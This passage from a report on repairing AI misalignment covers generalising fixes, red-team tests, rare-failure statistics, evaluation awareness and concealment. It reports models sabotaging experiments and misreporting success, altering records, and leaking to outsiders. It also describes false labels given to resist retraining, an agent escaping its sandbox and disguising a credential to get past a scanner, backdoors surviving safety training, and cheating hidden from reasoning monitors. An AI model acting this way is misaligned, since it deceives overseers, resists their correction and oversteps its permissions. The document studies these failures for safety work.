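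A large collection that emphasised such stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and suggest any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

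A change made before chat training could easily disappear later, so the team ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and this difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. This suggests that a model can learn a great deal about its intended character without fully adopting it.

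The team also used a wider range of situations in reinforcement learning. Most of the existing exercises consisted of a harmful request in a chat, with a short system prompt or none. The team kept the requests but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use. Misconduct in the staged tests then fell somewhat faster during training. Because the team made both changes together, the tools may explain only part of the improvement. Still, the exercises improved the model's behaviour as an agent, even though it never acted as one during them.

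These results come from one company's tests of its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and the team can't fully explain them. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak, where the developer mainly needs the model to handle that situation. They object to using it against blackmail because they regard blackmail as one symptom of a much broader failure.

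### When a few examples repair a great deal

Some repairs have generalized from far less data. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment when models fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as code with security flaws, began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of further training can reverse this. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and training it on about 120 examples of secure code then reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% on the main test. A similar amount of correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault, reduced them to 0.5%.

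The repair that used health advice suppressed the broad misbehaviour but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the repair that used secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal after either repair.

The paper's explanation involves features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can identify and adjust. One feature is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misbehave like a comically evil character, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. A model that has developed a generally bad character from training on insecure code can therefore lose it through training on good examples of almost any kind.

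Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adjusting a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and could return misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits Anthropic's success with stories about good AIs, although the two teams studied different failures.

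Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then repaired each model by training it for ten passes on a single example, a refusal of a question about bypassing security checks.

| Model | Harmful requests accepted at first | After harmful training | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
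| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The effect depended on the choice of example. In a Llama 2 model that accepted 95.2% of harmful requests after harmful training, the best general refusals reduced the rate to 0%, while a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%. Scores on tests of general knowledge and conversation barely changed, but neither test is designed to detect over-refusal.

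According to Zhang and colleagues, one example is enough because different refusals push the weights in nearly the same few directions, almost opposite to those of harmful training. But Mistral and Qwen ended only a little below the rates they started with. The refusal mostly recovered what earlier safety training had taught, so the result gives little reason to expect one example to teach a model a new behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* likewise limits its claims to emergent misalignment, not all misbehaviour.

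### Lessons that carry over between tools

Experiments on agents have also produced both outcomes. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tests several defences, some of which train the model while others give it records of past experience. The team prepared each defence on 55 tasks involving files, then tested it on eight other kinds of tool or website, including a database, a shopping site and Reddit. Without a defence, 41.0% to 63.4% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. One method, MAGE, reduced this to between 15.9% and 33.6%, so its protection carried over to the new settings, but many attacks still succeeded. The paper's own method did better still in nearly every setting.

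*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the improvement in safety remained after later training for helpfulness. Based on earlier work on chatbots, the team had expected the helpfulness training to undo most of the safety training. The paper covers legitimate requests that an agent could carry out in a dangerous way, rather than requests for harm.

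Deleting every visible instance of a failure from the training data can still leave enough to teach it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with adversarial instructions generated records of an agent at work. The researchers removed the harmful actions and fine-tuned other models on the remaining data, but those models still became misaligned. The researchers conclude that the tendency was spread thinly through that data, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of steps, but they did not establish where.

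### Automated repair of ten failures

Most developers have neither a clear theory of each failure nor the time to test dozens of repairs by hand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for repairs to ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking, each in a small open model. Five agents at a time read earlier research, proposed repairs, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and shared their results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the team rejected any repair that significantly harmed mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

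Each repair had to do well on three to five benchmarks that approached the failure differently. For jailbreaks, these disguised harmful requests with odd strings of characters, role-play or rewording. On each benchmark, the team measured how much of the possible improvement the repair had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. A repair that closed 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks scored zero, even though its ordinary average was 50%, because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together. An agent therefore couldn't succeed if it neglected one form of the failure.

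For all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring repair also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected repairs also worked on larger models, and in almost every comparison they reduced misconduct in Petri audits. Petri is a program in which one model plays the people and systems that another model interacts with, over several turns, to draw out misbehaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark on which to improve their score, the results did not carry over. Varied tests made the repairs carry over, much as varied exercises had helped Claude.

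The best automated repairs also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had made proposals for. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and probably benefited from luck. The team also caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same repair to get a higher score by chance.

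In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. The repaired model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent had used the same kind of Petri audit to choose among its repairs, so this result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations than the tests on small models are. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

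*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues respond that they chose failures with existing benchmarks, so their results did not depend on anyone's judgement of the research. This is a fair response for sycophancy or jailbreaks, but, as they acknowledge, it does not address failures that have no benchmark yet.

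### New failures in the summer of 2026

Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to its production models since Opus 4.5. If those methods changed a general disposition, the models should also behave better in situations unlike blackmail. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, went looking for new failures in simulated workplaces and described four:

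- In an AI laboratory, an agent objects to an experiment on a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a successful run.
- A founder who is closing his company asks for help in hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. Some models altered the company's records.
- A model has to label whether another model obeyed its operator, and learns that a truthful label will train future models not to refuse. Claude models often gave the false label.
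- An AI company publishes a misleading safety result. Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a post that would alert outsiders.

The table shows how often several models failed, in 20 runs for each workplace scenario and 90 for the labelling test.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Unauthorised changes, disclosed | Altered records | Leaks to outsiders | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
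| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 12.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 | 14.4% |

The numbers aren't a fair ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing them on particular models. For the labelling test, they chose refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, such as mass surveillance. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes it harder to show that training has removed a failure.

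With those cautions, the Claude results are mixed. None of the Claude models secretly sabotaged the experiment, and Opus 4.8 altered the founder's records only once. But it gave false labels in 74.4% of cases where a truthful label would train away a refusal. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the false label would train away the refusal, the rate dropped to 3.3%. Opus 4.8 could evidently recognise the right label but gave the wrong one to protect behaviour it considered good.

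Training a model to reason from principles may have contributed to this. A model trained this way can apply those principles where its developer wanted only an accurate report. Nobody has tested this explanation, for instance by comparing versions of one model with and without such training. If it is right, the labels resulted from a disposition that generalized too broadly, which training on near-copies of the blackmail test would have been less likely to cause.

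### When a substitute appears

In the summer tests, models also moved to the nearest permitted option within a single task. Opus 4.5 identified the employee as the remaining route only after the simulated company blocked its email to outside auditors and a channel shared with other AI companies did not accept posts from AI assistants. In the labelling test, some judges had argued that an ethical refusal counted as compliance with a higher rule. After the researchers tightened the definition to exclude this, Sonnet 4.6 argued in one case that a model that followed Anthropic's guidelines had complied because Anthropic was the real operator.

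But the nearest permitted option was often harmless. Under the tighter definition, the rate of false labels from Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. In most of the other cases it declined to give a label, which Anthropic permits. A model's behaviour after a correction depends partly on whether it has an acceptable alternative.

The same is true in training. In the bank example, the developer could keep the penalty for oversized transfers and raise the reward for reporting the limit from 0.6 to 1.3. The best policy would then report the problem 96% of the time, even though the developer had never thought of split payments. A penalty discourages only the options it covers, whereas a high reward for the right action makes it more attractive relative to every alternative. The agent may start to report limits that don't apply, so the training also needs harmless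 cases that look similar.

A model is most likely to replace a corrected failure with another when training still rewards the original failure. This happened with Composer's needless questions and the booking assistant's attempts to talk users out of booking, because training kept reinforcing any tactic that increased the reward. Claude's blackmail seems to have had a different origin. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that it came from a gap in training, the model had no reward to gain from finding a replacement, which may be why the correction lasted through reinforcement learning. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in an environment that encourages it.

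### Conditions for a repair to spread

Training can therefore change behavior in cases unlike its examples, but some repairs work only in cases close to them. The table lists the conditions that have separated these two outcomes so far.

| Condition | Repairs that spread | Repairs that stayed narrow or failed |
|---|---|---|
| What the examples contain | Good decisions with carefully written reasons | The right action in near-copies of one test |
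| How varied the training target is | Several benchmarks with different forms of the failure | A single benchmark |
| What the model learned before | Good behaviour that later fine-tuning had suppressed | Safety lessons from chats, with none about using tools |
| Where the failure came from | A gap in the training data | A reward that still favours the failure |
| How the developer cleaned the data | New correct examples, even from another field | Removal of the visibly harmful actions only |

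None of these conditions guarantees success. The evidence for the first comes mainly from one company, and the best results with tiny datasets come from reversing damage that researchers had just caused. A failure that survived a developer's full training process may be harder to remove.

The training set for the Excel macro that deleted a user's rows already has varied settings and harmless cases that look similar, and the table suggests some additions. The examples would explain why the model should ask before a deletion that nobody can undo but may not need to before a reversible one. In some, the model would advise a person who is about to clear a shared folder, and in others it would have tools and clear the folder itself. The engineers would keep one setting, such as an agent tidying an email archive, out of training and use it to test whether the model applies the lesson there too.

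## Checking that a failure is gone and not hidden

Engineers who retrain a model to ask before deleting a user's spreadsheet rows still need to check whether the repair worked. A lower failure rate could mean that the model has become careful in general, or only with spreadsheets. The failure may also have become too rare for the tests to catch, or the model may have recognised the tests and behaved better than it would with a real user.

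### A test plan

It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least effort and gradually move to cases less like the one in the original report. In the first five steps, the engineers also run the old model, because a test that the old model already passes can't show an improvement. They switch off any temporary instruction or filter during these steps so that they test the weights alone.

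| Step | What the engineers do | Result that would show a narrow patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay the report | Send the original request, with its spreadsheet and earlier messages, several hundred times | The macro no longer deletes rows but overwrites them with blanks |
| 2. Reword it | Try paraphrases, translations and other spreadsheet layouts | Failures return when the user writes "wipe" instead of "clear" |
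| 3. Change the situation | Test other settings with the same suspected cause, such as the email archive kept out of training | The failure rate is close to the old model's |
| 4. Try harmless look-alikes | Ask for deletions whose meaning is plain | The model asks a question anyway, so it has learned to react to the word "delete" |
| 5. Rerun old repairs | Repeat the tests from every earlier repair | An old fault has come back, so the new patch has displaced an earlier one |
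| 6. Release in stages | Give the model to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone | Failures are much more common in real use than in steps 2 and 3 |
| 7. Measure in use | Have experts check random conversations from before and after the release | Complaints about spreadsheets fall, but careless deletions elsewhere are as common as ever |

Suppose the old model destroyed data in 30% of runs in every setting, and the new one does so in none of the replays, 3% of the rewordings and 26% of the runs with an email archive. The correction worked for spreadsheets but barely carried over to email archives. With only the replays and rewordings, it would have looked like a complete success.

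Step 5 can produce false alarms. If a developer has 200 old tests, and each has a 5% probability of showing a decline when nothing has changed, about ten will show a decline by chance. Engineers can rerun those ten on fresh samples before they delay a release.

In step 6, developers should measure how often the failure occurs at each stage, not just whether users like the model, because A/B tests of user approval failed to reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy.

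### Turning red-team findings into tests

A tester's notes on a successful attack have to be turned into a test before they can be used to check every new version of a model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this. Staff have a model write variations on the testers' prompts, and they choose an automatic way to grade the responses.

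Testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 had found gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write more prompts like the ones the testers had tried. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each prompt or rewritten it enough. Some findings need a new kind of measurement. When testers discovered that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI built an evaluation that detects any departure from the assistant's assigned voice.

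The results of these tests go out of date. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a finding describes one version of a system, and a later version may no longer have the problem or may have a worse form of it.

Developers can also make a test less useful by training on it. If a model hasn't been trained on a set of prompts, its score on them indicates how it will handle similar new prompts. Once the developer trains it on those prompts, or on near-copies as Anthropic did with its blackmail test, the score mostly indicates whether the model has learned the set.

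Choosing between repairs by their test results has a milder form of the same effect. If 20 candidate repairs each have a true failure rate of 5% and are tested on 200 prompts, the average candidate will fail on ten prompts, but the luckiest will typically fail on only about five. A developer who picks that one will report a failure rate of about 2.5%, half the true figure, although nobody trained on the test. It is safer to use one set of prompts for training, another for choosing between repairs, and a third that engineers run only on the final choice. If they then change the model in response to a failure in the third set, they need new prompts for the next check.

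### What zero failures can prove

Even a fresh test with no failures leaves room for many. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

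p ≈ 3 / n

If a repaired model gets through n trials without a failure, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 failures in 100 million comparable requests a day. To bring the bound down to 100 failures a day, the engineers would need three million clean trials. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the engineers can't establish that from the test.

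The trials also have to be independent. If the engineers ran 100 prompts 100 times each, and every prompt either always or never triggers the failure, they have tested only 100 cases, and the bound is 3%. A grader that recognises only 60% of failures also raises the bound for 10,000 trials from 0.03% to 0.05%, or 50,000 failures a day.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can get more information from the same prompts by estimating how likely each one is to cause the failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that has produced a hundred good answers may still produce a bad one in every thousand. Developers can estimate the probability by sampling many answers, or sometimes by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

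Much of the danger in a large release comes from the few worst prompts, and the team found that these get worse in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The relationship is approximately

−log Q(n) = C / nᵏ

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten worst prompts in the test.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-worst prompt (one in 100) fails 0.1% of the time and the worst (one in 1,000) fails 1% of the time. In base 10, −log Q falls by a third, from 3 to 2, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this trend continues, it falls to 1.33 at 10,000 prompts and 0.89 at 100,000. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore fail about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%, although no prompt in the test failed more than 1% of the time.

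Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be. In the tests on dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, their method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on all the prompts. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, a convenient substitute for harmful answers in general.

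Forecasts from ten prompts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. But if engineers forecast before and after a repair, they can detect when it lowers the average failure rate but barely helps with the worst prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

Tests built from old failures are a poor guide to how often a failure will occur in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such tests with a simple alternative at OpenAI. They took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removed identifying details, deleted the old model's last answer, and had the new model answer instead. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These counts served as a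 forecast, which the team checked after the release by running the same graders on real conversations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of 13 cases. A set of prompts that had provoked failures in the past was right in seven of the 13, about as often as guessing would be. The median forecast from the replays was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a failure that really occurs ten times in 100,000, an error of that size would be a forecast of 15 or about seven.

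Some forecasts were much worse. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.4, while the replay-based forecast was 1.7. The team attributes most of its large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. For GPT-5.4, the replays also did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, since many rates barely changed. They were more useful for rates that did change.

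The study excluded conversations with attached files, which leaves a gap in its evidence on the spreadsheet repair. It also regenerated only one answer per conversation and left out business customers and Codex users.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because a new model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, so the model did little better than guessing.

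Outsiders can use public chats instead. Forecasts for GPT-5 models based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

A sample of replayed conversations can't show whether very rare failures are gone. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

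Engineers can improve their chances of finding failures by searching where they are likely. OpenAI's research blog describes LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose conversations to check. The failure rate in a sample chosen this way has to be adjusted to estimate the overall rate. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of conversations, and experts find 50 failures in 5,000 flagged conversations and none in 5,000 unflagged ones. Flagged failures then make up 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of all conversations. By the rule of three, unflagged failures could add up to about 0.06%. The search has found 50 examples to learn from, but most of the uncertainty about the overall rate comes from the unflagged conversations.

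### Tests built from incidents

Replays of ordinary traffic reveal little about a model that can do something its predecessors could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed how the model would behave when something blocked its way. Asked to post some results only to Slack, the model instead followed a conflicting instruction in the project's documents. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later.

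OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, which kept it within its limits for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step in the credential case could have looked acceptable on its own. According to the company, versions that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in use. Tests built from incidents need this kind of evidence, although OpenAI gives no figures.

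Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small number of the original situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it hadn't timed out. Its consequences were minor, but a severity rating based on the worst plausible outcome would have been higher.

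Replaying an incident without a repeat of the failure is also weak evidence, by itself, that the failure is gone. OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same thing twice, because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the model originally failed in one run out of 20, a single replay would pass 95% of the time even without a fix.

The company reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. It published that statement on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were taking part in a hacking test, so the statement about internal use may well have been correct. Measuring failures while a model is in use can therefore miss those that occur in uses nobody is measuring.

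### When a model recognises the test

All these results are harder to interpret if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways: they asked a separate copy of the model whether a record came from a test, checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and checked for any reasoning about oversight.

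| Source of the record | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Staged tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The copy could read the whole record and had been told to classify it, so the first column shows what GPT-5.2 can recognise, which may differ from what it noticed while working. The copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", and some of the real conversations it mistook for tests were homework.

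Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes its behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change the model's awareness but keep the task the same. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers made them unaware of a test, and less when researchers made them aware of it. He put the share of cases with such awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning.

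A developer who can't intervene in this way can at least split the results by whether the model mentions being tested. Suppose it does so in 268 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in two of those, or 0.7%, but misbehaves in 40 of the other 732, or 5.5%. The overall rate of 4.2% then probably understates the problem. The split doesn't prove this, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the least likely to lead to misbehavior for other reasons.

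### When training hides the failure

Visible misbehaviour has become less common in the most capable models. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research asks whether these models are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. Four studies are relevant to this question, but they differ considerably in how closely they resemble ordinary training.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. After supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and training on attacks, the models looked safe, but the planted behaviour could survive all three. In some cases, training on attacks taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Because the setting was artificial, the experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a concealed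 behaviour, but not that ordinary training creates one.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a kind of cheating that had arisen in the company's normal training. As an experiment, they trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when its visible reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Such reasoning became rare, but much of the cheating continued. A developer who trains away suspicious reasoning can therefore lose the best means of detecting the underlying failure.

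In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop production models, including o3, from secretly breaking rules. Covert misconduct fell sharply in staged tests but did not disappear. According to Hobbhahn, some of this training also at least doubled the models' awareness of being tested. Since that awareness by itself reduces misconduct, part of the improvement may not extend to real use. Nobody has established how much of the improvement awareness explains.

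The newest study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), examined versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, and did not test a repair. The researchers changed what each version believed about its grader, then gave it a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Whether the model kept its promise had come to depend much more on what it believed would be rewarded.

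Højmark and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking. It makes correction harder to check, because a model that follows its grader gives the same answers as one that follows its developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, points out that training a reward-seeking model against misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what is rewarded. The patched model would behave well wherever it expected that kind of grading, and its score would not distinguish it from a model that follows its developer's intentions.

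The researchers had implanted the false beliefs in this study, and users never had access to these versions of o3. The results varied between tasks. They don't show that any released model is hiding its intentions, and a model can seek reward without planning to deceive anyone. But OpenAI's own reinforcement learning run strengthened the tendency, even though the run wasn't an attempt to produce a bad model.

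### Other reasons for a lower failure rate

Concealment is only one possible explanation for a good result, and usually not the first to suspect. The table lists the other explanations and the evidence that would suggest each one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The repair worked | The rate falls by a similar proportion in staged tests, replayed conversations and real use |
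| Chance | The improvement shrinks or vanishes on fresh prompts |
| Users now ask for different things | The old model also fails less often on this month's requests |
| The grader misses a new form of the failure | Experts who read a random sample of passes find failures among them |
| The test differs from the real service | The model already in use gets a different failure rate in the test from its rate with users |
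| A filter or instruction stops the failure | The failure returns when engineers switch it off |
| The model does less of everything | It also refuses or botches harmless look-alikes |
| Concealment | The rate rises when the signs of a test disappear, or the damage continues after the visible reasoning has become clean |

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used the check in the fifth row to explain their errors. They replayed conversations with the model already in service, so any difference from its real failure rate had to come from the replay. Without this check, their low forecast for calculator hacking might have seemed to result from the model behaving better when tested.

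To test for concealment, engineers can run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one reconstructed from real work, and compare the failure rates. They should judge both by what happened to the files, since a model's reasoning can omit what it is doing. Asking the model about the failure, or staging an obvious conflict between its grader and its user, is less reliable. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 took such a conflict for a test and wrote the code the user would want.

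A model's internal activity can help show whether a failure is gone when its output doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Awareness of a grader is not misconduct, but if the repaired model starts deleting files when engineers suppress that awareness, its restraint depended on thinking it was being graded.

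These checks, like any other test, can become less reliable with use. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it as a reward in training. If one did, a model could learn to pass that check too. Engineers who find signs of concealment therefore do better to look for the reward or data that caused it than to train the model on the check's score.
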